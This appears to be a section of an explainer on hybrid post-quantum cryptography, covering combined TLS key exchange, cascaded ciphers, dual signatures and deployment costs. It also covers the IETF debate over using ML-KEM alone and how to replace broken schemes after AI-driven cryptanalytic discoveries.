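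Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron, in *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3*, describe how TLS turns the two secrets into one:

1. The browser and server run both exchanges at the same time.
2. They join the two 32-byte secrets end to end and hash the result.
3. They derive the encryption keys from that hash and the transcript, which is the record of all the messages they have exchanged so far.

Suppose an attacker can compute the X25519 secret but ML-KEM is sound. The ML-KEM secret then looks like 32 random bytes to the attacker, since anyone who could tell the difference would have broken ML-KEM. Without those bytes, the attacker can't predict the output of a good hash function. The same argument works if ML-KEM is broken and X25519 is sound, so the hash output looks random whichever secret the attacker knows. *Split-key PRFs and Extended Hybrid Security for KEM Combiners* (Millerjord, Stebila and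 Steckel) cites a general proof of this kind that Giacon, Heuer and Poettering published in 2018.

It would be simpler to XOR the two secrets, but that fails against an attacker who can send messages as well as listen. The standard definition of security lets the attacker send altered messages to the server and learn the resulting keys, because careless software sometimes reveals them. Say a recorded connection used the key W ⊕ S, where W came from a weak scheme and S from a strong one. If the server still has the same public keys, the attacker can recover S without breaking the strong scheme:

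1. The attacker encrypts a new secret, R, with the weak scheme.
2. They send it to the server together with the strong scheme's half of the recorded message. The server derives R ⊕ S.
3. They XOR this with R to get S, then break the weak scheme to get W.

Hashing W and S together stops this attack, but leaving out the transcript allows another. A dishonest designer could build a scheme in which two different encrypted messages give the same secret, as happened by accident in KINDI. The attacker replaces the weak scheme's half of the recorded message with a different one that gives the same secret, and the server derives the original key again. If the hash covers the transcript, the altered message gives a different key. Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues warn in *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* that their security analysis depends on the TLS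 transcript and may not apply to other protocols.

The secrets also need fixed lengths, because otherwise "12" followed by "3" would look the same as "1" followed by "23". Stebila and colleagues add that secrets of varying length have led to attacks that measure how long the hash takes. Finally, the hash function shouldn't come from the designer of either scheme.

### Two ciphers in sequence

A user who doesn't trust a machine-designed cipher can encrypt each message with AES and then encrypt the result with the machine-designed cipher. The two ciphers need independent keys. If they shared a key, a dishonest designer could propose a disguised version of AES decryption, which would undo the AES encryption and leave the message readable. A trapdoor that recovered the machine-designed cipher's key would also reveal the AES key.

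In 1993 Ueli Maurer and James Massey showed that a combination of ciphers is at least as hard to break as the cipher applied first. Suppose AES is applied first and the machine's cipher second. Anyone who could break this combination could also break AES alone, however bad the machine's cipher is. They could take a message encrypted only with AES, encrypt it again with the machine's cipher using a key of their own, and then run their attack on the result.

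The guarantee doesn't extend to the cipher applied last. In ASCII, the usual encoding for plain English text, every byte starts with a 0. A cipher could encrypt blocks starting with 0 well but leave blocks starting with 1 unchanged. It would protect English text when used alone. But if a cipher that just flips every bit is applied first, every block reaches the second cipher starting with 1 and passes through unchanged, so an eavesdropper can recover the text by flipping the bits back.

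A cipher that withstands chosen-plaintext attacks doesn't have this problem, because it stays secure whatever its input. Cryptographers expect modern ciphers to withstand these attacks, so the order should rarely matter. But applying the more trusted cipher first takes no extra work.

Encrypting with two ciphers in sequence protects against the failure of one, but takes longer than using a single cipher. If each has a 128-bit key, the combination doesn't give 256-bit security, because a meet-in-the-middle attack can search for the two keys separately. This attack takes about 2^129 steps and an enormous table.

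### Two signatures

For signatures, the signer signs each message with both schemes, and the recipient accepts the message only if both signatures are valid. Forging the pair requires forging a signature in each scheme, so the pair is secure if either scheme is.

The recipient's software must require both signatures. If it accepts either one, an attacker needs to break only the weaker scheme. If some recipients accept one of the signer's keys on its own, an attacker can also remove the other key's signature and present the remaining one as an ordinary signature. The signer can prevent this by using keys reserved for the pair.

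### What a deployed hybrid costs

Kwiatkowski and colleagues give the number of bytes that each side sends to agree on a key:

| Scheme | Browser sends | Server sends |
|---|---|---|
| X25519 alone | 32 | 32 |
| ML-KEM-768 alone | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| X25519 with ML-KEM-768 | 1,216 | 1,120 |
| P-384 with ML-KEM-1024 | 1,665 | 1,665 |

Almost all of the cost comes from ML-KEM. Dropping X25519 from the hybrid would save 64 bytes out of 2,336, or less than 3%.

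Both calculations take well under a millisecond on an ordinary processor, so a person loading a web page won't notice them. They matter more to a very busy service. If X25519 takes a server 0.1 milliseconds per connection, a service accepting a million new connections per second needs 100 processor cores for that calculation.

Most large sites and browser makers have accepted these drawbacks. According to Cloudflare's *PQC support*, Chrome, Firefox and Safari use the hybrid by default. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported in December 2026 that post-quantum encryption protected 73% of the human traffic reaching its network (Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*).

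### When both schemes fail together

The proofs for these constructions show that an attacker has to break both schemes, but not how likely both are to be weak. Suppose each scheme has a 5% chance of being weak. If the weaknesses are independent, the chance that both schemes are weak is 5% × 5% = 0.25%.

Now suppose that 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a cause that would make both schemes weak at once. When that cause is absent, each scheme is weak with a probability of 0.03 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.031. The chance that both are weak is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.031² ≈ 0.021. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why adding more schemes with the same shared cause hardly helps:

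| Schemes combined | Chance that all are weak, if independent | Chance that all are weak, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.0% |

Two schemes from the same mathematical family could both be weakened by a single discovery, such as a new attack on structured lattices. CIRG therefore recommends hybrids that combine different mathematical foundations. However, a scheme with a different foundation may have keys too large for some protocols. Classic McEliece relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, but its smallest public key takes 261,120 bytes, according to Stebila and colleagues, and TLS allows at most 65,535.

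Two AI models from different companies have been trained on mostly the same papers, so they are not independent designers. Even if one proposes a lattice scheme and the other a code-based scheme, both could repeat a mistake from the same textbook.

Combining schemes can also fail if a dishonest designer has a secret attack on the partner scheme. Suppose an AI company that could secretly break 256-bit elliptic curves proposed a new scheme with a trapdoor, and users paired it with X25519 as a precaution. Other attackers would still have to break both schemes, but the company could read everything encrypted with the pair. Users should therefore choose the partner scheme themselves, preferably one that even someone with the designer's skills would find hard to break.

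The two halves can also share software. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that the browser recovers the exact random value that the server chose for ML-KEM. If the server's random number generator had a trapdoor like the one suspected in Dual EC, an attacker could connect as an ordinary visitor, use that value to work out the generator's state, and then compute both the X25519 and ML-KEM secrets for other visitors. Malicious code in one half could also copy the other half's secret, so users of a machine-designed scheme should also check who wrote its code.

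### The dispute over ML-KEM alone

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, has argued for about a year over whether to publish a specification for using ML-KEM without an elliptic curve. The first two rounds of comments ended without consensus. After a third, in July 2026, the working group's chairs declared rough consensus in favour.

*Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. A European Commission official asked how the chairs had weighed the responses, and they declined to release further analysis. Ivezic accepts the decision to publish but criticises the chairs for giving a fraction that nobody else can reproduce.

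The specification, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), was awaiting publication in the autumn. The IETF's registry will mark ML-KEM used alone with an "N", meaning the IETF has made no statement about its suitability. The registry marks the hybrid of ML-KEM and X25519 as recommended.

Bernstein, Curve25519's designer, is one of the main opponents of using ML-KEM alone. On the cr.yp.to blog, he compares the elliptic curve to a seatbelt, because it adds almost no overhead and limits the damage if ML-KEM fails. His strongest argument is that ML-KEM's reference code has already needed three rounds of emergency patches against attacks that measure how long it takes to run, and that most other ML-KEM libraries have needed patches too. If such an attack reveals only the ML-KEM secret, X25519 still protects the connection.

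Bernstein also argues that attacks on lattices keep improving. In 2010 researchers estimated that breaking one type of lattice scheme in dimension 256 would take about 2^150 operations. Later papers reduced that estimate a few bits at a time, and FrodoKEM, which builds on the 2010 scheme, now uses much larger dimensions. Two more speed-ups appeared in late 2025, and a February 2026 paper claims to save a few bits against ML-KEM by exploiting its structure.

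Daniel Apon, who worked on lattices at NIST while it was standardising ML-KEM, argued against combining X25519 with ML-KEM in a March 2026 message to the IETF TLS mailing list. He now represents a large vendor that plans to use ML-KEM alone in its main communications platform. X25519 sends less data than ML-KEM but takes longer to compute. For a web server with a fast connection, he called the hybrid "the *worst of both worlds*".

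Apon also said that ML-KEM had been through a decade of open international review and that opponents had offered no new attacks. Many vendors will support ML-KEM alone only if the IETF publishes a specification, because their customers want products that work with other companies' systems. Apon wants ML-KEM alone to be optional, and his company is considering hybrids for some of its systems. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, similarly argues that publication gives those who choose ML-KEM alone a stable specification.

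Bernstein has the better argument for most users, because a 3% saving in data is a poor reason to remove a working safeguard. Apon makes a reasonable case for allowing the alternative where computing time is scarce. But he relies on a decade of review, which a new machine-designed scheme would not have had, so the case for pairing such a scheme with an established one is much stronger.

### What the AI discoveries did to each half

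The IETF's third round ended before the AI discoveries of late 2026, which affected both halves of the hybrid. The November lattice papers gave opponents of using ML-KEM alone a new attack to cite, though it is impractical and needs a quantum computer. X25519 doesn't protect against a large quantum computer, so the hybrid has always relied on ML-KEM alone for that. Users who want two safeguards against a quantum computer need to add a different kind of post-quantum scheme, such as Classic McEliece.

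The December warnings cast doubt on the X25519 half. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the secret discoveries affect X25519, but like P-256 it uses a curve of about 256 bits. Mozilla still prefers X25519 with ML-KEM-768, which makes sense because the ML-KEM half protects the connection even if X25519 is broken. When a server doesn't support this hybrid, Mozilla now plans to favour P-384 over X25519 alone.

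A weakened half can still provide some protection. If the secret attack took 2^80 steps for each X25519 key, the gaming card described earlier would need about 1.4 million years to break one. A government might do that much work for a few important connections, but not for every connection it had recorded.

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said the post-quantum standards rely on different mathematical principles from the systems they had weakened. This suggests that the two halves of a combined scheme are fairly independent, but one result about logic problems, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has already led to new attacks on both. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use the result, and the Bochum group's elliptic-curve algorithm also builds on it. Nobody has shown that any of these attacks matters at real key sizes.

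### Replacing a scheme that fails

Users can also prepare to replace a scheme quickly. According to Free Press Journal, the NSA said in its December advisory that being able to replace cryptography matters as much as its strength.

TLS makes it easy to introduce a new scheme. Each combination of schemes has an identifying number, and the browser sends a list of the combinations it supports so that the server can pick one. A new scheme needs a new number and software updates at both ends. Removing the old scheme is harder because many browsers and servers fall back to it when the other side hasn't been updated. Someone eventually has to turn it off and accept that some connections will fail.

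Certificates take longer because more organisations are involved. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* explains that, before Chrome's March 2027 deadline for P-256, every affected website needs a new certificate from an authority that doesn't sign with that curve. More than 60 authorities use P-256, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*, and one authority's key can affect millions of sites. By contrast, Mozilla says its systems for cancelling bad certificates protected Firefox users within three hours of the disclosure of a November incident.

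Many hardware devices use a built-in algorithm to check that their software is genuine, and Coin Insider notes that this algorithm can be impossible to replace once the device is in use. The NSA recommends isolating and monitoring systems that can't be fixed immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. US federal systems have until 2030 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, even after the government brought the deadline forward.

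Anyone who adopts a machine-designed primitive should install a backup from a different mathematical family at the same time and test switching to it before they need to. In an emergency, they could then make the switch by changing a setting, at least in software.

Replacing a scheme does not protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The recording contains the public keys and encrypted secrets from the original connection, and an attacker who later breaks the old scheme can use them to compute the connection's key. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. A medical record that has to stay private for 30 years after someone sends it needs encryption that will last that long, so a hybrid has to be in place when the record is sent.

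Signatures that only prove a website's identity during a live connection are less urgent, because an attacker who learns to forge them later can't impersonate the site in connections that have already ended. Signatures on contracts have to remain convincing for longer, but the contracts' owners can have the documents signed again with a new scheme before the old one fails.
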